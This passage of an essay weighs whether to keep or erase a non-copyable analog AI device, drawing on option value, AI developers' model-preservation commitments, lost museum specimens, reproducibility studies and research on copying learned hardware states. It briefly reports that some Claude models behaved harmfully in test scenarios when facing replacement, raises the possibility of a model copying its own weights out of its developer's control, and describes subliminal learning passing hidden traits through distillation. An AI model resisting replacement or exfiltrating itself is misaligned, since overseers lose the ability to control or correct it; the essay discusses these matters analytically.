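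Without the historian, the owner would know no more in a year than now. The owner would then reuse the chip, because that would be worth 9, while keeping the state for good would be worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 on average. Waiting would therefore give 7 after upkeep. Clearing the device now gives 10, so the owner should not wait.

With the historian, the owner will keep the state if the lake was notable and reuse the chip if it wasn't. The average is

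0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 9 − 2 = 13.2,

so the owner should wait. Four times out of five the historian will report that the lake was a pond, and the owner will end up with 7 when clearing the device at the start would have given 10. Waiting was still the better choice, given what the owner knew.

The historian's information adds 6.2, the difference between 13.2 and 7. Waiting costs 2 in upkeep and 1 in delay, so the owner gains 3.2 overall. The 6.2 is the option value under Fisher's definition, and the OECD chapter uses "quasi-option value" for the 3.2. The chapter warns against treating quasi-option value as a separate part of a thing's worth. The 13.2 already accounts for it, so an owner who added something more for "keeping options open" would count the same benefit twice.

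If p is the chance that the lake was notable, waiting breaks even when

40p + 9(1 − p) − 2 = 10,

which gives p = 3/31, or about 10%. The owner should clear the device now if the chance is lower than that. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 40. If the last trace of a notable lake were worth 20, waiting would give 9.2 and the owner should not wait. The OECD chapter reports a similar lesson from a study of forests in Costa Rica. Allowing for uncertainty did justify keeping more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. Anyone who uses such figures for a learned state also has to put its value on the same scale as the laboratory's next project, and people who think the state has final value may doubt that this is possible.

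The learned state may also decay while the owner waits, since analog weights drift. If there is a 30% risk that a year's drift will ruin it, the chance of ending the year with a valuable state falls from 20% to 14%. The average becomes 0.14 × 40 + 0.86 × 9 − 2 = 11.3, which is still better than 10. Waiting is no longer worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 52%.

An owner who never wants to clear anything could say each year that the answer may come next year. Suppose the survey papers are so badly catalogued that, if the lake was notable, a year's search has only an even chance of showing it. Waiting the first year is then barely worthwhile, at 10.1 on average against 10 for clearing the device immediately. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the lake was notable drops from 20% to 11%, and the chance that a second year would show it is under 6%. If reusing the chip is then worth 9,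 or 8 after another year, the owner should clear the device, because waiting a second year is worth only 7.8 on average.

All these figures assume that the historian will report whether or not the owner keeps the device. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in another paper, *Quasi-Option Value*, and Arrow and Fisher assumed it too. But some information comes only through acting. If engineers could find out what the state contains only by cutting the chip open, the owner would learn nothing by keeping it on the shelf for a year. The laboratory might also learn something only by training the new model, such as whether these chips can be retrained at all, and that would count in favour of clearing this one.

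### Why ignorance is not enough

The argument from quasi-option value therefore fails when no one expects to learn anything. Suppose the owner knows everything about the lake but is unsure whether being a record of it is good in itself. Philosophers have been arguing about Moore's unseen world since 1903, so keeping the system for another year is unlikely to settle the question.

People who want to save endangered species often use a simpler argument:

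1. Nobody knows whether this thing will turn out to be valuable.
2. So it may turn out to be very valuable.
3. So we ought to keep it.

The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the argument from ignorance. He discusses it in *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism*, an essay that is partly an attempt to find better reasons for preserving species, and a summary from Oxford University Press lists this argument among those he finds lacking. A set of teaching notes, *The Value of Biodiversity*, quotes his reply: "Out of nothing, nothing comes." If we know nothing about what a thing is worth, our ignorance gives us no reason to keep it. The notes also describe his example of air travel. Passengers know there is a small chance that the plane will crash, but they fly anyway for a fairly modest benefit that they will almost certainly get. So a chance that a loss will prove terrible does not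 mean we should do whatever it takes to avoid it.

The argument from ignorance also supports too much. Nobody knows what the retrained chip might lead to, so the same three steps would support clearing the device. They would also support keeping the random charges on a chip that has learned nothing, or the strips of paper in a shredding bin.

Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, thinks that Sober misdescribes the conservationists' argument, which Attfield reads as an argument from probability. People know something about how often species have proved useful, and that gives them a rough chance for a species that no one has studied. This is a fair defence of the conservationists, but it makes their argument depend on the record of past cases. Suppose laboratories had kept 200 retired devices for ten years and found unexpected value in six. If nothing else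 were known about the next device, its chance would be about 3%, well below the 10% that the owner needs. A device would also be worth less if many others could do the same job, as the economists Simpson, Sedjo and Reid argued about species. The record would have to concern comparable things, and no such record exists for hardware-bound systems because hardly any have been built.

Donald Maier, an independent scholar, goes further than Sober. In a dispute with the biodiversity researcher Daniel Faith, he holds that option value in Faith's sense gives no support to the conservation of biodiversity. One difficulty is that people who appeal to option value usually begin by saying that they don't know which species will prove beneficial, and it is hard to see how they can then justify counting on the benefit. Arrow and Fisher's result avoids this problem because it starts from a probability and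 a date by which more will be known, but an owner who can't supply either, even roughly, can't use it. The OECD chapter allows that when nobody can estimate the chances today, waiting may still help if time is likely to reveal them.

### What AI developers have promised to keep

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given reasons of this kind for keeping its old models, though those models can be copied. On 4 November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and to be able to offer past models again.

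The document lists four drawbacks of retiring a model, and three of them don't depend on the model's welfare. Researchers lose a model they could have learned more from. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. And in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved harmfully when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely. The fourth, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

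The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, notes that none of the measures requires believing that current AI systems are conscious. He quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who dismisses the talk of model welfare as science fiction but fully supports archiving weights. Mowshowitz also suggests a fifth reason, which Anthropic does not give, that the models are key parts of our history. Of the five, only this reason comes close to the view that a model could be worth keeping for its own sake.

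The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts the reasons about users and research but rejects the one about harmful behaviour. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking a model into doing something dangerous, it should not have built and released that model. This is an objection to building and releasing the model, and a company that has already done so may still be safer if it keeps the weights.

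The first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments was Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026. Retirement usually means that nobody outside the company can use a model. But Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company has kept this one available to paying users of its website and, on request, to developers. It chose Opus 3 because the model was unusually interesting to study and many users loved it. It has not promised to do the same for every model. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list for customers, the company had retired six more Claude models by August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is due to retire on 30 November. Anthropic writes there that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

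Other developers had not gone as far when Anthropic made its promise. Mowshowitz wrote at the time that he had seen nothing like it from another AI lab. OpenAI brought back a withdrawn model in 2025, but did so because customers complained. Developers that publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 8B, in effect leave preservation to anyone who downloads a copy.

### Users' attachment to a model

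When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, but soon restored it as a "legacy" model after a public outcry. Häggström thinks users' attachment to GPT-4o was misguided, because its flattering, servile manner could reinforce their prejudices. A welfarist would count both the users' distress at losing the model and any harm its flattery did to them. A follower of Scheffler would also ask whether the model was worth valuing.

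People who missed GPT-4o were attached to a type. Any machine running the same weights would have satisfied them, so OpenAI could restore the model within days. The technician who has looked after the laboratory device for three years is attached to a token, the particular device, and her employer cannot restore it once its state is gone.

A stored file doesn't help users either until somebody runs it, and running it is the expensive part. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Mowshowitz gives two reasons for the expense. Engineers have to keep each old model working as the company's systems change, and the company must either keep machines ready for occasional requests or make users wait while a machine loads the model. Anthropic held a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, and the model's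 replies included a request for more support for attached users. Anthropic then published a page of advice for people who have to change models.

### Storing a file and keeping a device

If the laboratory's system were a file, the laboratory could save it, start the new project at once and run the old system on another machine if the lake proved notable. That would be worth 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18, less the cost of storage. Even a 1% chance that the old state was valuable would add 0.4, far more than a little disk space costs.

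For *Model weight preservation*, the philosopher Bradford Saad asked three chatbots what it would cost to store one copy of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and what it would cost to preserve all the hardware that runs it. Each estimated that storage would cost under $100 a year and that preserving the hardware would cost a million to a hundred million times as much, not counting the other uses of the hardware that the company would have to give up. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence for the exact figures, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were far off. Saad doubts that any company would preserve the hardware, since it could not then run later models on it.

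Anthropic describes its promise to preserve model weights as a small, low-cost step, so the promise is poor evidence of what a company should or would give up to keep a hardware-bound system. The closest evidence is Opus 3, which Anthropic pays to keep running. The company chose that one model because it interested researchers and was popular with users.

If the owner of a hardware-bound system buys a second chip at cost c, the owner can start the new project at once and keep the old device until the historian reports. This option is worth 10 − c − 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 − c, even if the old chip has no other use afterwards. It is better than clearing the first chip if c is less than 6, and better than delaying the project if c is less than 2.8. The decision could therefore depend more on the price of blank chips than on the philosophy of value. A company with a thousand trained devices and a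 limited budget would still have to choose which to keep, and it should give priority to those it expects to learn something about soon.

### Keeping a danger

The calculation has so far assumed that a kept system can do no harm. Häggström imagines a model that has been in use for some time when somebody discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons or breaking into computers. People have kept finding new abilities in models for months after release, so testing beforehand may not rule this out. The company would have to shut the model down quickly. If it kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or an AI system, perhaps the model itself, might copy them out of the company's control. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case. He also thinks the case is plausible enough that the company should not have made the promise.

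Saad finds the worry fairly compelling but draws a milder conclusion. He thinks people should generally avoid irreversible acts, and values Anthropic's promise partly as a precedent for that. He argues that an absolute promise would not be credible anyway, and that people might more readily believe one with explicit exceptions for safety. A reader of Häggström's post suggested another compromise, in which the company would keep a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility for researchers to study, then delete it on a fixed date.

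Deleting the weights is irreversible, but so is their theft, since nobody can recall copies that have spread. The general advice to avoid irreversible acts therefore favours neither deleting nor keeping them, and the owner has to compare the risks. In the laboratory example, waiting was 3.2 units better than clearing the device. A 1% chance of an accident that did 320 units of harm would cancel that advantage. A device that spots faults in instruments poses no such risk, but one that had learned to find weaknesses in power stations might.

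Governments have faced this choice over smallpox. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two years earlier, the virus had killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Two laboratories, in Atlanta and Koltsovo, Siberia, officially hold the remaining stocks. In 1996 the organization's member states agreed to destroy them in June 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed this, mainly so that scientists could finish work on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests.

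As Martin pointed out, nobody thinks a disease like smallpox ought to exist, so the case for keeping the stocks rests only on what researchers can still learn from them. That case gets weaker with each project they complete, while the risk of an accident remains as long as the vials exist. The delays in destroying them also show that an expiry date is hard to keep, because somebody usually wants to do one more study.

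Destroying the vials would not remove the danger completely. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health. Scientists have also published the virus's genetic sequence, and by 2018 a Canadian team had built the related horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Smallpox is like a copyable system in that someone with the sequence and enough skill could make it again. Destroying the vials would therefore be less final than it looks, which weakens both the case for keeping them and the hope that destroying them would make anyone safe.

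A dangerous system would be easier to control if it were bound to its hardware. Nobody could send it over a network, and a thief would have to take the device itself. The owner could guard one room until the research was finished and then clear the chip, knowing that no working copy remained. Someone could still train another device to do the same thing, perhaps from recordings of the old one's outputs, so the owner would have to guard those recordings as carefully as the chip.

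## Scientific value, with lost specimens as the comparison

An owner who waits before erasing a device usually hopes that somebody will learn something from it. Welfarists accept this as a reason to wait, and so do philosophers who think that knowledge is good for its own sake. On either view the device's scientific value is instrumental, and it lasts only while people can learn something from the device that they couldn't learn more easily elsewhere. Museum curators have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers, and they have lost enough specimens to war and fire to show how far a good record can replace a specimen.

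### Why curators keep specimens that scientists have already described

A scientist who doubts a published description needs the specimen to check it. Later scientists may also use the specimen to answer questions that nobody could ask when it was collected. Biologists now extract DNA from the skins of birds stuffed by Victorian collectors, who knew nothing of DNA.

Zoologists also use specimens to settle which species a name refers to. When they name a new species, they tie the name to one specimen, the holotype. If ten beetles named as one species turn out to belong to two, the name stays with the species that includes the holotype, and the other species needs a new name. Zoologists call the holotype a type specimen, but philosophers would call it a token, not a type.

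### Munich, Rio de Janeiro and Peking

In 1912 the fossil collector Richard Markgraf dug up part of a huge dinosaur at the Bahariya Oasis in Egypt. It had spines up to 165 cm tall along its back, and the palaeontologist Ernst Stromer named it *Spinosaurus aegyptiacus* in 1915. *Spinosaur taxonomy and evolution of craniodental features* recounts that a British air raid destroyed the holotype in Munich during the Second World War. Stromer's descriptions, his drawings and two photographs survive.

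Palaeontologists later found more *Spinosaurus* bones in Morocco, and *Spinosaurus is not an aquatic dinosaur* describes how a partial skeleton from there allowed a fuller reconstruction than Stromer's. Researchers now argue about how well the animal was adapted to life in water. Some of their evidence comes from oxygen isotopes in tooth enamel and from how bone fills the marrow cavities of the hind limbs, and they could not study either from a drawing.

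A careful record of a lost specimen can still support a lot of new work. Kellermann, Cuesta and Rauhut (2025), in *Re-evaluation of the Bahariya Formation carcharodontosaurid*, studied another of Stromer's Egyptian dinosaurs, which was destroyed in Munich in 1944. They had his publications, a cast of the inside of the braincase, and two previously undescribed photographs. One, from an archive in Tübingen, shows the skeleton mounted in the museum. From this material they identified a horn about 3 cm high on the snout, which no other member of its family is known to have. They concluded that Stromer had assigned the animal to the wrong species, and they placed it in a new genus, *Tameryraptor*.

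Other questions can't be settled from the surviving record. Stromer mentioned no air openings in part of the nasal bones where related dinosaurs usually have them. He listed such openings as a difference between *Allosaurus* and his specimen, so his dinosaur probably lacked them, but nobody can re-examine the bones. Nor can anyone work out exactly where Markgraf found the skeleton.

The fire at Brazil's National Museum in Rio de Janeiro on 2 September 2018 destroyed most of a collection of about 20 million items. A five-tonne meteorite and the collections in other buildings survived, and staff recovered most of the broken skull of Luzia, one of the oldest known human skeletons in the Americas. Staff had also scanned some objects before the fire. But the museum lost about five million insects, and recordings of Indigenous languages that in some cases no longer have any speakers. Entomologists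 can collect more insects, though not from a forest that farmers have since cleared, but no one can make new recordings of a language whose last speaker has died.

The Peking Man fossils, which belonged to about 40 early humans (*Homo erectus*), disappeared in December 1941 while their keepers were trying to ship them from China to the United States. The anatomist Franz Weidenreich had described them in detail, and good casts survive. The casts were accurate enough for excavators to match new pieces of skull, found at the site in 1966, to casts of pieces from the 1930s. But a cast records only the outer shape. Researchers have been able to scan the internal structure of a few teeth from the site that went to Uppsala in Sweden in the 1920s, but they cannot do this for the teeth that disappeared.

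### Appointing a replacement

The International Code of Zoological Nomenclature, the rulebook for animal names, allows zoologists to replace a lost type specimen. Under Article 75, they may choose a new one, called a neotype, if they believe that no original survives and that the species cannot be defined objectively without a type specimen. They may not do this routinely. They must explain why they think the original is lost and how they tried to trace it. They must also show that the neotype fits what is known of the original and comes from as close as practicable to the same place and layer of rock. If the original turns up, it normally becomes the type specimen again.

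The Moroccan skeleton became the neotype of *Spinosaurus aegyptiacus*, but Evers and colleagues rejected the choice in *A reappraisal of the morphology and systematic position* (2015). They argued, among other things, that other large meat-eating dinosaurs from the Moroccan rocks differ from those at Bahariya, so the spinosaurs might differ too. *Geology and paleontology of the Upper Cretaceous Kem Kem Group* replies that some features are found only in the Egyptian and the new Moroccan specimens, and that a skeleton is better than a few drawings and two photographs. It adds that even a cursory comparison counts against the claim that the other dinosaurs differ, and gives *Carcharodontosaurus saharicus* as an example.

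That example now looks weak. Stromer had assigned the skeleton to *Carcharodontosaurus saharicus*, but Kellermann and colleagues renamed it after comparing the Egyptian and Moroccan animals in detail and finding that they differ in many respects. This does not prove that the *Spinosaurus* neotype belongs to the wrong species. But if it is the wrong species, what researchers have learned from it about *Spinosaurus aegyptiacus* applies to a different animal.

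Species names depend less on the original specimen than one might expect. The first specimens of *Carcharodontosaurus saharicus* were two teeth from Algeria, which seem to be lost. A Moroccan skull became the neotype in 2007, so when the Egyptian animal turned out to be different, the Moroccan one kept the name. The holotype of the new species is the Egyptian skeleton, which had burned in Munich 80 years before the name was published. The surviving record was enough to fix the name, but researchers cannot recover from it anything that Stromer and his photographers left out.

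### Published studies that lose their model

Researchers who work with language models often depend on models that a company owns and can withdraw. Codex, a model that OpenAI built to write computer code, is the best-known case. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported that in March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex. A search had found 96 papers with "Codex" in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI said that researchers could apply for access for a limited period.

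The withdrawal was less abrupt than the announcement. OpenAI's status page entry *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure of the main Codex model on 2 June, so the company was still running it then. OpenAI's official list, *Deprecations*, includes the model twice, the second time with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024.

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat software-engineering studies from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen studies used OpenAI models and seemed to come with usable code and data, but only five would run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. One of the five had tested ways of adding information to a prompt to improve a model's code summaries. Nobody could repeat the parts that used Codex, which made up most of the work and included the tests of each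 addition on its own.

Part of the same study used a model that was still available. With that model, the combined additions, which had originally helped, made summaries of code in two programming languages worse. The original researchers had not recorded which version of the model they used, so the first result may have been a fluke, or the model may have changed. AI Snake Oil had warned of this problem.

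Missing files affected six of the 18 studies, and so did unrecorded or conflicting versions of supporting software. Withdrawn models were a less common obstacle, affecting at least four. Keeping every old model would not have rescued most of these studies.

But the problem is growing. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the company had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to do so within two years. They want authors to give a model's exact version, as clinical researchers give the lot number of a drug. A name like "GPT-4o" covers several versions, so giving the exact one helps establish which model was used, much as a type specimen helps establish which species a name refers to. This is only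 a partial solution, because a company can also change a model without changing its version name.

Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights, but this does not commit it to letting outsiders study them. Tessera and Janus (2025), who campaign against retiring models in *On Deprecations*, argue that companies lack the incentive and the range of interests to ask every worthwhile question about their old models. They also point out that researchers may later have questions nobody thought of while a model was in service.

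Loss is easy to prevent when a system can be copied. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with public weights when a result has to be reproducible for years, and archiving the weights with the paper. Few researchers do this yet. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) assessed models that analyse maps and satellite images, and found that 96.8% were on the code-sharing site GitHub, where an owner can delete them at any time. Only 1.6% were in a permanent archive. Archived models can also become unusable when their file formats go out of use. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (2025) describes a tool, written by particle physicists, that converts trained models into plain computer code or a standard format.

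None of this would save the laboratory's analog device, because its settings do not work on another chip.

### What the device could teach that its logs could not

The laboratory's three years of logs record the instruments' readings and when the device gave a warning. They cannot show what the device would have done with readings it never received. If there are ten instruments and each reading can take ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ possible combinations. One set of readings a minute for three years makes about 1.6 million, so the logs cover less than 0.02% of the combinations, even if none repeats.

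This matters most when someone wants to know why the device does what it does. Suppose it gives more false warnings in the afternoon. The laboratory is also warmer then, so either the heat or some daily pattern in the readings could be responsible. Nobody can tell which from the logs if every afternoon was warm. If the device is still running, a technician could cool the room one afternoon and see whether the extra false warnings stop.

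Something similar has happened with ordinary models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits an earlier study by the same researchers, in which some families of models had seemed not to respond. The researchers could not tell from their records whether the models had failed or their software had cut them off too soon. They could not repeat the original failure either, because those models were no longer available. Four of the eight model variants in the study were gone a month after the measurements.

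The inside of the device might also be worth studying. Analog circuits learn to compensate for their own defects, and someone who measured each transistor and its charge could see how this one did it. Future instruments may measure things in such a circuit that present ones can't, just as scanners have revealed the inside of the Uppsala teeth.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers are studying this particular device or devices like it. If a paper claims that chips of this design can learn to spot faults, other laboratories can test the claim by training their own. They need to be able to, since a result that holds for only one chip is weak evidence about the design. Scientists need the original only when they cannot get another example of what they are studying. Palaeontologists were in this position with *Spinosaurus* until the Moroccan finds, and researchers would be in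 the same position with the device that learned from the drained lake if its logs are lost.

The device also preserves evidence less well than a fossil does. A bone in a drawer changes very little in a century, but the device's charges drift, so anyone checking this year's claims a decade from now would be testing a somewhat different system.

### Reasons to clear the device anyway

Most specimens in a large museum get very little attention. If 100 researchers each examined 1,000 objects a year, they would need 200 years to examine 20 million once. Kellermann and colleagues note that nobody had re-examined even Stromer's famous Egyptian skeleton in detail for almost 30 years. Their result shows that a neglected record can still overturn an accepted view, but not that this happens often. Curators cannot tell in advance which specimens will matter, which is a good reason to keep those that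 cost almost nothing to store.

An analog device costs more to keep, because its chip can't be reused. The laboratory could also spend the upkeep money on new research. To find out whether these chips learn better from noisy readings, it would be better to train ten new ones, five on noisy readings and five on clean ones. The old device would add only a single case with an uncontrolled history. For most questions about how such hardware learns, researchers would learn more from the new chips.

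Finally, studying a specimen sometimes requires destroying it. In 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student researching the climate history of eastern Nevada, wanted to date a very old bristlecone pine. Researchers normally drill out a thin core, and accounts differ on why he did not rely on that method. With permission from the US Forest Service, he had the tree cut down. He counted 4,844 rings, and a later count gave 4,862, which made it the oldest tree anyone had dated.

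Many people regard the felling as a scandal, and it is hard to defend. Nobody knew how exceptional the tree was until it was dead. But Currey learned its age, and slabs of the wood survive, so other researchers can recount the rings. Overwriting a chip for an unrelated project is worse in this respect, because it gives no information about the old state and leaves nothing to re-examine. Engineers could instead reset the device's charges one at a time to see which ones its skill depended on. This would gradually destroy the learned state, but they would learn from it in the process. An owner who has already decided to clear the device loses almost nothing by letting them do this first.

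### What to record before clearing it

The losses in Munich and the failed attempts to repeat studies of language models suggest what records a laboratory should keep. Those records are useful even if no second system can imitate the original from them.

- The instrument readings themselves. Candela, Dobreva and colleagues (2025), in *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage*, ask whether archivists could keep a description of a model's training data instead of the data. That is a real problem for a model that learned from much of the internet. Here the readings come to about 16 million numbers, which fit in some 60 megabytes.
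- The measured properties of every transistor, along with its charge. The charges mean little without the defects they compensate for.
- The device's responses to inputs that it has never met, with learning switched off. A thousand inputs, ten times each, would take under three hours at one a second. Repeating them shows how much the responses vary by chance.
- The failures, with their causes where anyone can establish them, since the researchers who audited their own study could not do this afterwards.
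- The exact version of the hardware and of all supporting software, and the dates of every repair and change. *Model Maps* (2026), a scheme for documenting where models come from, distinguishes things that never change after their creation from things that do, and suggests recording when each was last updated.
- Links between all of these and any papers about the device. As *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026) points out, a model's scientific meaning depends on its connections to its sources and publications, and a folder of unlabelled numbers would soon be useless.

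The laboratory should put copies in a permanent archive, and more than one, since Stromer's photographs survived because some were not in the museum.

The laboratory should also announce the shutdown date well in advance. A record covers only what somebody thought to test while the device was running, and the laboratory's staff will tend to test what interests them. OpenAI gave Codex users three days' notice, but it now promises at least six months for models on general release, unless safety or legal reasons require less. With six months, other researchers could send inputs for the device to process, or come and measure it themselves.

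## How much of a learned state can be recovered

Whether clearing the chip permanently loses anything depends on what engineers could rebuild from the laboratory's records. They could write the same settings into another device, train a second system to imitate the old one's outputs, or train a new device from scratch on the same readings.

### Measuring the settings and writing them elsewhere

In the simplest analog circuits, an engineer can measure each weight, which is stored as a conductance. Applying one volt to the first input and none to the others produces a current that gives the first conductance. Some commentators in online forums therefore think that Hinton overstates the obstacle to copying. They suggest probing a trained chip one small group of elements at a time, working out an equivalent set of weights and storing them on an ordinary computer, from which they could be copied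 to any number of new chips. Others reply that the most efficient chips leave out the wiring needed for such probing, and that small errors add up when a system has learned to use its own defects.

In *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026), researchers estimated the weights in an analog chip using four sets of test inputs. They report that different methods can give different values for the same memory cell, because neighbouring lines disturb one another and components don't match. Repeating a measurement reduces only random error. If each reading has a random error of 2%, averaging 100 of them reduces it to 0.2%, but an error that shifts every reading the same way stays the same size. *Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks* (2025) calls such biases unavoidable in analog hardware.

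Writing the values into a new chip adds more error, because engineers adjust each cell repeatedly only until its conductance is within a set tolerance of the target. With the memory cells in *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025), this was accurate enough to distinguish more than 32 levels, or 5 bits. The values then drift. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) estimates that the precision of an image-recognition model's weights in one kind of resistive memory would fall from 5.67 bits (about 51 levels) after one second to 3.91 bits (about 15 levels) after five days. The phase-change memory in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) drifts much less and computed with more than 5 bits of precision, while comparable systems typically reach 3 or 4.

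A copy of the device's settings need not be perfect, because the settings drift anyway. A copying error smaller than a week's drift is little reason for concern.

The greater difficulty is that the device's behavior depends on its physical faults as well as its settings. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, explains that training on the physical array adjusts the weights to compensate for its fixed faults. Suppose one element always acts as if its weight were 0.1 higher than its stored value. If the circuit needs 0.5, training will settle on 0.4. Copying that 0.4 to an element without the fault gives 0.4, and copying it to an element with the opposite fault gives 0.3.

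An engineer who knows about both faults can correct for them by writing 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. This works for simple offsets. But when each element's behaviour depends on the voltages around it, the engineer needs an accurate model of the whole circuit, and *Understanding and Embracing Imperfection* describes the gap between such models and real hardware as a major obstacle.

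The old settings are easiest to restore on the chip they came from, because its faults are still there. If the laboratory could record the charges, run the new project and then write the old charges back, the only errors would come from measuring, writing and ageing. The laboratory's device is assumed to be impossible to copy or back up, which rules this out. The owner of a real device should check whether this is possible before giving up either the old state or the new project.

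### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) shows what happens when the settings are copied perfectly and only the hardware differs. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections a user can configure by software. He wanted a circuit that would hold its output at 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and at 0 volts for the other. The task is easy with a clock, but he allowed none. The circuit had only a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, and each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

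Thompson evolved the circuit rather than designing it. He started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a configuration of the corner. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining strings, favoring high scorers, and flipping two or three bits at random. Then it tested the new set.

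The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input to the output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes were gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson ran the process for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find which ones the circuit needed. It needed only 32, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of these unconnected cells still severely damaged performance. He suspected that it acted on its neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also depended on temperature, and its output became unsteady when he put a 60-watt bulb near the chip.

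Thompson expected that such a circuit would probably fail on another chip of the same model. He tested this indirectly by loading the final set of 50 strings into a different corner of the same chip. The string that had performed best in the first corner scored about 7% lower there. Another string came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. At five seconds a test, those generations would take about seven hours, compared with weeks for the original. When he moved the new set back to the first corner, its best string again did worse, but another worked perfectly.

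The quick recovery depended partly on having 50 variants to choose from, which the owner of a single trained device would not have. But it suggests that an imperfect copy can be a good starting point for further learning, as Jin and Chaffey found when their worst simulated circuits relearned to sort irises.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on one chip to produce pulses at a chosen frequency, then loaded its settings onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz with a quite different signal. An oscillator the team had designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of one another. This was a small test of one evolved circuit, whose frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz even on its own chip.

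Thompson's evolved circuits depended on one chip because he used only that chip to select them. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of any one chip would score badly. He wasn't sure it would work. If it does, engineers who know in advance that they will want copies can train for them, with some loss of efficiency.

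### Training a second system to imitate the first

Distillation copies only what the device does, not its physical details. Engineers call the old system the teacher and the new one the student.

1. They choose a set of inputs, such as archived readings and combinations the instruments never produced.
2. They run the teacher on each input and record its output.
3. They run the student on the same inputs and measure how far its outputs are from the teacher's.
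4. They adjust the student's weights to reduce the difference, and repeat until it stops shrinking.
5. They compare the two systems on inputs that they left out of the training.

The engineers can record either the teacher's answer, such as "fault", or the probability it gives to each possible answer. Probabilities are more informative, since a teacher that is 51% sure of a fault and one that is 99% sure give the same answer. A common measure of the difference between student and teacher is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

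Σ p_S × ln(p_S / p_T),

where p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to an answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose the teacher gives 70% to "fault" and 30% to "no fault". A student that gives 50% to each has a divergence of 0.087. If training moves it to 60% and 40%, the divergence falls to 0.023, and it reaches zero when the two agree exactly.

A student model can match its teacher on every test and still work differently. If two readings always rose together in the archived data, the teacher might have learned to rely on one and the student on the other, and nobody would find out until one reading rose without the other.

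### Hidden traits that pass to the student

A student model can also learn more from its teacher than the engineers intended. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a second copy of the model on the rest. After this training, the second copy is more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

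Cloud's team did not find this effect between models that began training from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, then under suitable conditions any step towards matching the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in the teacher's general direction, which can give the student traits not mentioned in the outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the effect to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model towards the trait when added to its internal signals.

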